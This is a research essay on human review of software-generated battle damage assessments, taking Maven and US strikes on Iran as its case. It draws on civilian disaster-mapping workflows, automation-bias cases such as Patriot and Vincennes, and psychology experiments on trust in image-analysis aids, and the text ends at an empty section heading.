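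According to the Journal, after a strike, software combines ordinary images, radar, heat signatures and mass spectroscopy, which identifies substances from the masses of their molecules, and produces a list of possible conclusions. Most civilian software gives a single label instead. For the shelter, the list might include "bomb exploded inside", "bomb damaged the outer layer only" and "bomb failed to explode". A reviewer with that list knows there are at least three explanations to tell apart, but may not consider a fourth, such as a hit on the wrong shelter, if the software leaves it out. The Journal did not mention whether the list comes with probabilities.

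Much of the press coverage of AI in the war was about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven Smart System at the time. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on and that Maven's damage assessment components are older than any language model. It lists strike damage assessment as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and matching weapons to them. CSIS's list of the platform's main capabilities does not include damage assessment, although Palantir does not present that list as complete. The public evidence that Maven helps find targets is considerably stronger than the evidence about how it assesses damage.

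Klare adds that the system can review damage assessment reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If so, a shelter wrongly reported as destroyed, for example, might be left off the next list before anyone had looked at it again.

No public source describes how US forces organised reviews of damage assessments in this war. It is not known whether a person approved each label or only the exceptions, how long a review took, whether reviewers saw confidence scores or the older image, or how often they changed a label. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists post-strike assessment among the targeting tasks that AI tools support, and says that the degree of human oversight in Iran "remains unclear". The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the software produced. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir gave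 Newsmax a comment on how well Maven had performed.

Outside scrutiny has focused mostly on the choice of targets. For example, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) disputes the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm. But military officials told the Journal that they worried about over-reliance, which they summed up as "The computer said to do this." Their worry is a reason to study over-reliance, but it doesn't show how often reviewers deferred to the software.

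### The arithmetic of 13,000 targets

A force would want analysts to review assessments instead of making them because there are so many targets. Over 38 days, 13,000 targets averages about 342 a day. No military publishes how long its analysts take, so suppose one needs 20 minutes to assess a target from scratch and two minutes to check a label made by software.

| Period | Targets a day | Hours at 20 minutes each | Hours at 2 minutes each |
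|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 333 | 33 |
| Average to 11 March | 458 | 153 | 15 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 114 | 11.4 |

If each analyst does eight hours of this work a day, the average daily workload over the 38 days requires 15 people for full assessment and two for review. The first day's workload would require 42 people for full assessment and five for review.

A force that can hit 342 targets a day could supply fifteen analysts, but they need training for different target types, the same people may be needed to find new targets, and the first day requires nearly three times as many as the average. A team of eight could fully assess 192 targets a day, so it would fall behind by 150 a day and end the campaign with 5,700 targets unassessed. The realistic alternative to a quick review is therefore sometimes no assessment, or one that arrives after the commander has had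 to choose between a restrike and moving on.

The estimate also leaves out repeat looks, which analysts may need if cloud covers the target on the first pass or a later image shows tow marks outside the shelter. If each target needs three looks on average, full assessment takes 342 hours a day and review takes 34.

A force could also mix the two methods. If reviewers spent two minutes each on four-fifths of the targets and 20 minutes each on the rest, an average day's reviews would take about 32 hours, or four analysts. Most of that time would go to the longer reviews, so the result depends heavily on who or what picks the targets for them.

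None of this shows that two minutes is enough. A reviewer can save 18 minutes only by skipping something the operator used to do. That might be the search for files, which matters little, or the careful comparison of the two images.

### What civilian teams have published

Civilian teams have faced the same pressure of volume, and they have published their procedures. The closest comparison with BDA is the work of the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), whose analysts compare satellite images from before and after a disaster and mark damaged buildings by hand. Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe how the centre tested a system built around SKAI, a set of damage models from Google Research. It works in five steps:

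1. Analysts obtain the images, and a separate model or an existing map supplies the building outlines.
2. A general SKAI model, which uses only the image from after the disaster, produces a rough heat map of likely damage. Analysts use it to choose where to look closely.
3. Analysts label a sample of buildings by comparing the images from before and after.
4. A second SKAI model trains on those labels and classifies the remaining buildings, which may number in the thousands.
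5. An analyst reviews the output, corrects it where necessary and releases the map.

The same experts judge some buildings from scratch and then review the software's labels for the rest. They have already studied local damage by the time they see those labels, which seems to give them a real advantage over reviewers who start with a finished list.

UNOSAT compared this procedure with fully manual work on nine emergencies, including earthquakes, floods, cyclones, a fire and a volcanic eruption. On average the analysts covered seven times the area and produced "directional findings" in a sixth of the time, taking less than a day. Directional findings show roughly where the damage is and how severe it is, so the time saving doesn't apply to a finished judgement on every building. Headquarters staff who need to know about one particular shelter still need the slower building-by-building assessment.

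Accuracy was lower for individual buildings. SKAI reached 0.75 or above when the analysts gave it a large sample with enough damaged buildings, and the best models needed at least 500 examples of each class. At 0.75, a reviewer with 1,000 labels has 250 errors to find. Bromley and colleagues, who helped run the project, do not report how many errors the analysts caught or how accurate the maps were after correction. Their results are good evidence that the procedure saves time, but they can't show whether the final review works.

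An earlier project did compare software's damage assessments with observations on the ground. After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Microsoft researchers and the American Red Cross labelled 153 examples in a satellite image and trained a model on them. The model then estimated the damage to 1,347 buildings. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the process took under two hours for each satellite scene.

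They tested the result twice. Precision was 0.96 when measured against the judgement of people who looked at the same satellite image, meaning that 4 per cent of the "damaged" calls were wrong. It was 0.86 when measured against Red Cross inspections on the ground, meaning that 14 per cent were wrong. The two tests used different samples of buildings, and part of the gap arose because the ground test counted lightly damaged buildings as undamaged. Even so, a reviewer with only the satellite image would probably have approved some of the calls that the inspections contradicted.

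Robinson and colleagues call their procedure "human-in-the-loop". People labelled the training examples, checked the model against a random sample and retrained it until it did well enough. But no step required a person to approve the model's assessment of each building, so under a stricter definition of the term, people were at most "on the loop".

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a later deployment in which people did inspect every output by hand before it went to emergency managers. In Florida, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the team used a model to assess damage in images from small drones. The model processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds each. The paper doesn't say how long the inspection took, but at two minutes a building it would have taken nearly 14 hours. Once software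 works at that speed, review accounts for almost all the remaining delay, which makes it tempting to shorten the review.

The inspection was necessary. When Manzini and colleagues tested the model on disasters that were not in its training data, its F1 score, averaged over five damage classes, was 0.511, against 0.175 for random guessing. Building outlines that did not line up with the drone images cut its performance by at least 39 per cent, and people had to correct them by hand. The reviewers had built the system themselves and presumably knew its faults better than an ordinary user would. Manzini and colleagues say that they could not keep up this inspection in larger deployments, and they want future models to warn people when errors are likely.

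They also trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies. The course covered the limits of aerial images, which way the model tended to err, and how to request a deployment. Of the 21 people who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no. The researchers were surprised that the practitioners showed little interest in the model's accuracy and asked only one question about its evaluation. The practitioners mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit the software and reports they already used. They may have assumed that the developers were responsible for checking accuracy, which was the case at these two hurricanes.

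## Three views of the reviewing role

After the Florida hurricanes, the people who had developed the model inspected its output themselves and looked at every building. A military reviewer will often have neither their knowledge nor their time. Officers, engineers, political scientists and lawyers disagree about what review is worth in those conditions. Supporters of systems such as Maven think that having people review the software's output preserves human judgement and saves a great deal of time. Critics think reviewers end up endorsing whatever the software produces. The researchers Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Emelia Probasco argue that people can trust software too little as well as too much, that both errors do harm, and that training and procedure can reduce them.

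Nearly all the cases in this dispute concern choosing targets or identifying aircraft, so they bear on BDA only indirectly.

### Judgement kept and time saved

Some imagery is never looked at because there is far too much for any staff to view unaided. Supporters therefore argue that the fair comparison is between a label that a person has checked and no label at all.

The argument can hold even if software does worse than people on any one image. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. If the analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, and every image holds the same number of objects, they find 8.4 per cent of the objects, while the software processes every image and finds 60 per cent. The advantage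 is smaller in BDA because the force already has a list of the targets it struck. Compared with the tenth assumed here, the team of eight in the earlier example could fully assess 56 per cent of an average day's targets.

Supporters also claim that the result is more careful. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that its backers hoped AI would protect civilians as well as troops. The colonel who led the project won over the heads of one startup by arguing that AI would help people fight wars better and more precisely. Early models fell well short of this. Microsoft at one point settled for two classes, "people" and "vehicles", while experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. The models later improved. In 2022, US forces passed Ukraine the location of what they took to be a Russian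 mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later, when a slower process would probably have lost it.

Supporters most often cite a figure from the 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Troops practised finding, identifying and prioritizing targets and assigning them to firing units, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains.

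It is unclear how the smaller cell's performance matched the larger one's, because Probasco does not give the number of targets an hour, the time per target or the rate of wrong identifications. She reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, so "performance" probably means speed or volume. The two headcounts may also cover different groups, since the figure of 20 presumably leaves out the engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the staff of the 21 or more companies that supplied the software.

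*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also exaggerates the claim. It cites Probasco's brief as showing that the corps cut "the time needed to accurately target by a factor of 100". The brief reports a hundredfold difference in staff, but gives no such figure for time and no measure of accuracy.

The comparison is even less informative about BDA. Probasco describes the platform as carrying work from the firing units back to analysts who examine the damage, and it can store their assessments. She does not report that it made those assessments faster or better. If a cell of 20 can choose as many targets as 2,000 people once did, the damage analysts could have more to do.

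Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the earlier Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working twelve hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his own company's product, but the pace he described would leave little time for judgement in a hard case.

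Probasco's brief contains some evidence that people kept exercising judgement. Soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is real supervision, and it is evidence against the view that operators are passive. But a BDA reviewer has to notice one wrong label among many right ones, which is harder than noticing that software has become less accurate overall.

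### Review as endorsement

*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) makes the critics' case that having a person simply sign off whatever the software proposes protects nobody and is "a design failure". People's minds wander when they have almost nothing to do, and their skills fade until they can no longer supervise the system. The article's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that was more automated than its predecessors. Its operators saw error messages so often that they got used to pressing a key to continue, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses.

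The worry about skills applies fairly directly to BDA. An analyst who has spent a year approving labels has had little practice judging from scorch marks and tow tracks whether a shelter still functions.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, set out a more careful version in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She thought a high level of automation suited rigid tasks where the system rarely fails and nobody needs to improvise. Military command is different because conditions keep changing and no decision aid can be perfectly reliable. People tend not to look for evidence against a solution once a computer has offered it, and time pressure can make them least likely to check the software when it most needs checking.

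Cummings recommended giving software the repetitive work and keeping the person active in the decision. In BDA, software could fetch the images, line them up and outline the shelter, and the analyst would still judge the damage. That would spare analysts much of the data gathering Cukor complained about, and they would not be asked to approve a finished label. It would save less time than reviewing labels does, and supporters of review would object that some targets would go unassessed.

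Her argument about time applies only partly to BDA. A bombed shelter doesn't move, so an analyst can usually spend a few minutes on it. But 300 labels due by noon create time pressure even if no single label is urgent.

The critics' best-known military case is the Patriot air defence system. Breaking Defense reported that two of 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shot down allied aircraft. One was a British Tornado that the software had classified as an enemy missile, and the other was a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He described a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation.

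A 2005 report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. It also found that coalition aircraft made roughly 4,000 flights for every missile the enemy fired. With so few real missiles, even a low rate of false alarms meant that a "missile" on the screen could easily be a friendly aircraft. In BDA, the same problem makes "destroyed" labels unreliable in a city where few buildings are destroyed.

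Scholars of law and politics have extended the argument to AI decision aids. They include Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, writing on the targeting cycle (2025), and Ingvild Bode and Ishmael Bhila, writing on algorithmic bias (2024). Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as warning that militaries could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of the software's output if they introduce such aids badly. This matters legally because the laws of war require an attacker to take feasible steps to verify that a target is a military objective. A person who merely confirms the software's label has not actually verified the target. A restrike raises the same issue when nobody has questioned the "intact" label that prompted it.

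Reports from Gaza seemed to show this. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. Such a check would not catch a man marked by mistake. The officers also said that for low-ranking targets marked by AI, the army had dropped its usual damage assessment to save time, so they did not know whether the target had been killed. The Israeli military rejected the account and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

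Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, write that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If so, any fault lay more with the rules than with reviewers who had stopped thinking. Their objection does not cover the claim about damage assessment, which still rests on the anonymous officers' accounts. That claim matters most here because a force that skips the assessment loses its main way of finding out how often its software is wrong.

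In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike below are calculated from its figures.

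| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

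Other changes could explain both increases. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The designation removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The looser standard applied to only about nine months of the earlier period but could have applied throughout the later one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. His narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

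Shabibi's article describes another incident in which the software's contribution is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is right, the error was in judging who was in it. A BDA reviewer faces a similar problem when software correctly detects a hole in a shelter roof and someone still has to decide whether the shelter works.

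In all these cases, approving a wrong output can lead to an attack that leaves victims, survivors or wreckage for others to investigate, whereas approving a wrong "destroyed" label in BDA usually leads to no attack. So the lack of a BDA scandal like the Patriot shootdowns is weak evidence that BDA reviewers catch more errors.

### Errors in both directions

Horowitz, Kahn and Probasco accept much of the critics' diagnosis. The title of Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) is consistent with the critics' view. Probasco, who reported the figures of 20 and 2,000, also co-wrote one of the papers that warn about passive operators.

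They differ from the critics mainly in believing that organisations can correct over-reliance. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that leaders can reduce it through training, design and processes. One of their case studies compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper, concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can work, though mishaps remain possible. On this reading, the Patriot shootdowns are evidence of poor crew preparation more than of a flaw in supervision itself. Hawley's remark about inadequate training at least partly supports that reading.

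They also consider the harm of ignoring software that is right. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* describes a dilemma for soldiers. If they distrust a system, the money spent on it is wasted, and if they trust it, they may lose the ability or inclination to question it. In BDA, distrust can also lead to a needless restrike, which can be much worse than wasted money.

The main historical example is the USS *Vincennes*, a US cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, gives nearly the opposite account, saying that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and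 the crew trusted the system too much.

The Navy's 1988 investigation fits the first account better. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and had identified itself as military. But people who misread or misreport a display have not necessarily decided to distrust it. The *Vincennes* case is good evidence that a crew can misread or misreport correct data, but weaker evidence of algorithm aversion. A clearer display might have helped more than greater trust in the system.

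Kahn and colleagues think under-reliance gets too little attention, partly because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. They point to a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias, but the passage they quote does not mention under-reliance. In BDA, the tendency to excuse inaction would probably make people more forgiving of a commander who wrongly moved on than of one who ordered a needless restrike.

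Emphasizing training has its own difficulties, since the Patriot crews were trained to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues concede that if standing orders direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders and not with a biased operator. Their experiment at West Point only partly supports training, because cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians but rejected correct advice about as often.

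Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, offers a rival explanation for the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns, tracing both to flaws in how the military acquires and develops software. He also cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. In its review, the Navy said designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators who were proficient with older equipment. If Ding is right, training reviewers is a late response to a problem that began when the software was acquired and developed. For example, a screen that shows a damage label but hides the pre-strike image will handicap even a very good analyst.

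### Five questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of error is acceptable in return for speed. Much of the rest depends on five questions that evidence could answer:

1. How does trust in the software form? A reviewer who learns from its errors might come to trust it on warehouses and doubt it on hardened shelters. One who goes by its reputation, or by a high score on the screen, may trust it equally on both.

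2. Do reviewers catch errors when the images contain enough evidence to reveal them? Supporters of review need the answer to be yes at something like two minutes a label. Critics expect people to miss many such errors, however conscientious they are.

3. Does military training help? Horowitz, Kahn and Probasco need it to reduce over-reliance without simply making people more stubborn. It also matters whether experienced image analysts behave like cadets or Patriot crews, whose work is quite different.

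4. Can a reviewer learn how often the software is wrong? Soldiers could switch off a failing algorithm in Scarlet Dragon because they noticed that its accuracy had dropped. The true state of a bombed shelter may take weeks to emerge, and by then the reviewer may have approved thousands more labels.

5. Which procedures make people check? Cummings would have the analyst take an active part in the judgement, while Maven puts a label on the screen for a person to validate. Even a firm critic could accept review under a procedure that reliably led people to overturn wrong labels and leave right ones alone, provided it still saved enough time to be worth using.

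## How trust in an automated image judgement forms

Reviewers form their view of the software from four things: what they hear about it beforehand, what it shows them on screen, how well they can read the image themselves, and what they see it get right or wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on all four, mostly with people looking for vehicles or camouflaged soldiers in pictures. None of the experiments involved judging bomb damage, so the results apply to BDA only as far as the tasks resemble it.

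### What trust rests on

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It also argues that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Later researchers often start from this account.

On their account, sound trust needs an accurate idea of an aid's performance, process and purpose. For software that labels bomb damage, performance is how often the labels are right. Process is how the software produces them, for instance by comparing the pixels inside a building's outline in two images. Purpose is what the developers built it for, which may well have been assessing hurricane damage. An analyst who has heard only that the software is "90 per cent accurate" knows something about its performance, but cannot guess that it is likely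 to mislabel a shelter with a metre-wide hole in the roof.

Lee and See describe three ways people turn information about an automated aid into trust. The analytic way, which takes the most effort, is to watch the aid and work out when it performs well. People can also reason by analogy, putting the aid into a familiar category, such as "expert system" or "the tool the other team likes", and giving it the trust that goes with that category. The third way is to go by how they feel about the aid. An analyst with 300 labels due by noon will probably rely on the two easier methods.

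Spain's (2009) psychology dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, summarises two further ideas from Lee and See. *Resolution* is how closely changes in trust follow changes in the software's ability. An analyst has poor resolution if they trust the software equally on ordinary buildings and hardened shelters when it is much worse at shelters. *Specificity* is whether trust applies to a particular function or situation, or only to the system as a whole. An analyst with high specificity might trust the software to find a shelter's outline but doubt its damage label, or trust it less on the morning after a storm. An average trust score from a questionnaire can hide both poor resolution and low specificity.

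Trust also depends on how reliable people think they are. Spain describes a theory from the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues, in which people estimate the aid's reliability and their own, and trust the aid if it seems more reliable. This leads to the right choice only when both estimates are accurate, and people seldom know how reliable either is. A BDA analyst who has never learned how many past assessments were wrong will estimate both poorly.

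### What the analyst hears beforehand

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment fairly close to the work of military image analysts. It tested 12 expert analysts of radar images from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them military targets and the rest distractors. A simulated aid drew red rectangles around some objects, and the analysts clicked on everything they took for a target. Before each set of images, the researchers told them whether 80, 50 or 33 per cent of the aid's marks were real targets. The analysts also worked through mirror images of each set without the aid, as a baseline of roughly equal difficulty.

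| Share of the aid's marks that were real targets | Real targets the analysts marked | Distractors the analysts marked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.0%, up from 57.6% without the aid | 27.3%, up from 17.7% |
| 50% | 68.6%, against 69.1% | 23.3%, against 23.6% |
| 33% | 52.4%, down from 65.9% | 20.8%, down from 25.8% |

The analysts marked more real targets and more distractors with the good aid, and fewer of both with the poor one. Setter and colleagues conclude that the stated reliability changed how readily the analysts called something a target but had little effect on their ability to tell targets from distractors. A standard measure of that ability, *d′*, was a little higher with the aid at 80 and 33 per cent and a little lower at 50, but the differences between the three levels were not statistically significant. With twelve analysts and a dozen images per set, the study could easily have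 missed a modest improvement.

The shift is at least in the right direction. If half the objects in an image are targets, a mark that is right 80 per cent of the time is good evidence for a target, while a mark that is right only a third of the time is a reason to doubt one. Analysts who became stricter with the poor aid may have understood this, but they had been given accurate figures for its reliability. A force that moves its software to a new theatre may not have such figures to give its analysts.

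*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an American experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. Half the photographs contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage, and each stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. A "contrast detector" then reported whether a soldier was present, and the students gave their own answer. The researchers told different groups that the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, but the stated accuracy made no apparent difference to how the students misused the detector.

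The difference may come from the procedure as much as from the people. The Israeli analysts worked with all three levels and heard a new figure before each set, so they could easily notice the contrast, while each student heard only one figure, early on. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that repeating information about the detector's accuracy might have had more effect. A BDA reviewer who reads an accuracy figure once, in a training course, is closer to the student's position. NGA's accreditation of its models is similar information, and reviewers get it long before they see the label they have to judge.

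An aid's reputation affects people's judgements even when they have no accuracy figure for it. Spain had 115 participants search simulated radar images for hidden enemy targets with help from an imperfect aid. Some had an aid he described as an expert, and others had one he described as a novice. People with the "expert" raised more false alarms, reporting targets that were not there. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) describes the same problem in a paper Spain wrote with his supervisor: participants were likely to confirm targets that the "expert" system had identified wrongly. Both accounts come from one research programme, so they count as one piece of evidence. If the finding holds for analysts, calling a product "the Pentagon's standard platform" could make them more likely to accept its damage labels, even if no one has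 tested those labels.

### What the screen shows, and when

In the contrast-detector experiment, participants saw the detector's answer before giving their own. Their error rate, calculated as one minus the area under the curve, was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues take this as a sign that over-reliance was the more common fault. The figures alone don't establish this, because anyone who makes sensible use of a good aid will do worse when it is wrong. More worryingly, a detector with 60 per cent accuracy misled people in much the same way as one with 90 per cent.

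In related studies, participants answered first and then saw the detector's answer. After all the trials, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's in ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among those who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. In one of these studies, nearly a quarter of the participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves. The same report describes a similar experiment in which 67 per cent of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

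People relied on the detector when its answer came first and rejected it when its answer came second. The order may not explain this difference, because the two sets of studies also measured different things. In one, the detector could slightly influence each answer, while in the other, participants made a single all-or-nothing choice with money at stake. A student might let the detector influence their answer on every slide and still refuse to be paid on its performance. Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence, which seems right.

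Anchoring is another reason to think that order matters. People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little. Branch, Park and Hegdé (2022), in *Heuristic Vetoing*, studied this with camouflaged objects and concluded that anchoring can override the information in the image. A reviewer who opens the shelter image with "destroyed" already printed across the top is starting from a suggested answer.

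Confidence scores also influence trust. In Spain's experiment, the aid stated a confidence of 75, 50 or 25 per cent, and a comparison condition had no aid. Participants raised more false alarms as the stated confidence rose. Spain's data suggested that they judged by analogy rather than reasoning through what each percentage implied, which led to inappropriate trust when the confidence was low. A hurried reviewer could easily misread "destroyed, 25%" on a shelter as weak support for the label. If the score is calibrated, the shelter has probably survived.

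Setter and colleagues are more hopeful about confidence scores. They argue that if an aid scored each object separately, and the scores matched the real odds of being correct, analysts would accept high-confidence marks more readily and judge low-confidence ones more strictly, and so find more targets without a matching rise in false alarms. This is a prediction, because their own aid gave only one figure for a whole set of images. It also depends on the scores being calibrated, which the main damage benchmarks do not test.

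### How hard the image is to read

Analysts are least able to check an aid when they can't read the image themselves. In Spain's experiment, the stated confidence and the "expert" label also had their strongest effects when the images were poor. It is partly reasonable to give more weight to other evidence when an image shows very little, but an "expert" label is poor evidence that the aid is right.

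In *Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design*, Zelnio and Fendley (2018) designed an aid for classifying what an image shows, based on a study of how analysts do the job, and compared its use on ordinary photographs and radar images. People trusted the aid more on photographs, but their aided answers were more accurate on radar images. Overall, the aid made people more confident and more accurate but slower, which is a drawback for a force that adopts software mainly to shorten reviews.

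The gain in accuracy supports giving people aids, but how much it shows about their reviewing depends on how often the aid is wrong. In an invented test, people are right 60 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent with an aid. If the aid is also right 85 per cent of the time, they could have reached that score by copying every answer. If the aid is right only 70 per cent of the time, they must have corrected many of its errors. If it is never wrong, every remaining mistake came from rejecting good advice. The two averages are the same in all three cases, so they can't show whether people caught the aid's mistakes.

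If cloud hides a shelter and radar provides the only image, a reviewer who reads radar poorly may still do best to copy the automated label. Counting that reviewer as a second opinion would then be misleading.

### What the analyst sees it get right or wrong

Experience with an aid can correct a mistaken first impression, but it can also create a new one. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues reported three further studies with Cameron University students and the photographs of Fort Sill. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. According to Spain's summary, the researchers' explanation was that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember its errors.

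Learning why the aid might err led students to trust it and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A BDA reviewer who is told that the software sometimes mistakes shadows for holes might therefore usefully look harder at shadows, or might feel that the errors are now accounted for and check all the other labels less carefully. An explanation improves reliance only if it helps people identify which labels are wrong.

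Single failures also seem to affect trust more than a run of successes. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults in the system, and participants could check the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. In the second of two experiments, they tracked trust and automation bias over time and found that the aid's failures had stronger effects than good experience with it. Earlier experiments with the same simulation found that people who never saw the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnosis without a full check.

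Because one bad failure can undo a long period of comfort, this can protect against over-reliance, but only if the person finds out about the failure. A misdiagnosed life-support fault stays on the screen as a red warning light, while a working shelter labelled "destroyed" may give no sign of the error for weeks. Until it does, the reviewer counts the label among the software's successes, and trust grows from a record that includes undetected errors.

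Manzey and colleagues also describe three ways people come to follow wrong advice. In BDA, one reviewer might approve the label without opening the earlier image. Another might open both images, notice tow marks leading out of the shelter, and decide that the software must be right anyway. A third might look straight at the tow marks without taking them in. A review system's records would show that the first reviewer never opened the earlier image, but the other two would appear to have done a proper check.

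Trust also depends on the kind of error the system makes. Researchers who study alarms distinguish between acting when an alarm sounds and staying relaxed when it is silent. Spain's review of this work reports that false alarms mainly make people less willing to act on an alarm, while missed events mainly make them less willing to trust its silence. It also cites considerable evidence that false alarms do more damage than missed events. Other experiments have found that frequent false alarms can undermine trust in the alarm's silence too.

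For a reviewer who handles exceptions, the "alarm" is a flag that marks a shelter for a second look. If most flagged shelters turn out to have correct labels, the reviewer may start to approve them with little scrutiny. If somebody later discovers a wrong label that the software failed to flag, the reviewer may begin checking unflagged shelters too. Because reviewers open every flagged shelter, they see needless flags every day but rarely learn of missed errors. They would therefore tend to take flags less seriously with experience, even if the missed errors were the bigger problem.

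*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), published online in the journal *Human Factors* in February, reports an experiment on how the balance of an aid's errors affects trust and dependence in a simulated drone task that involved avoiding collisions. In such a task, an operator soon learns whether an alarm was justified, so even a clear result would need testing again on damage labels.

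### Saying one thing and doing another

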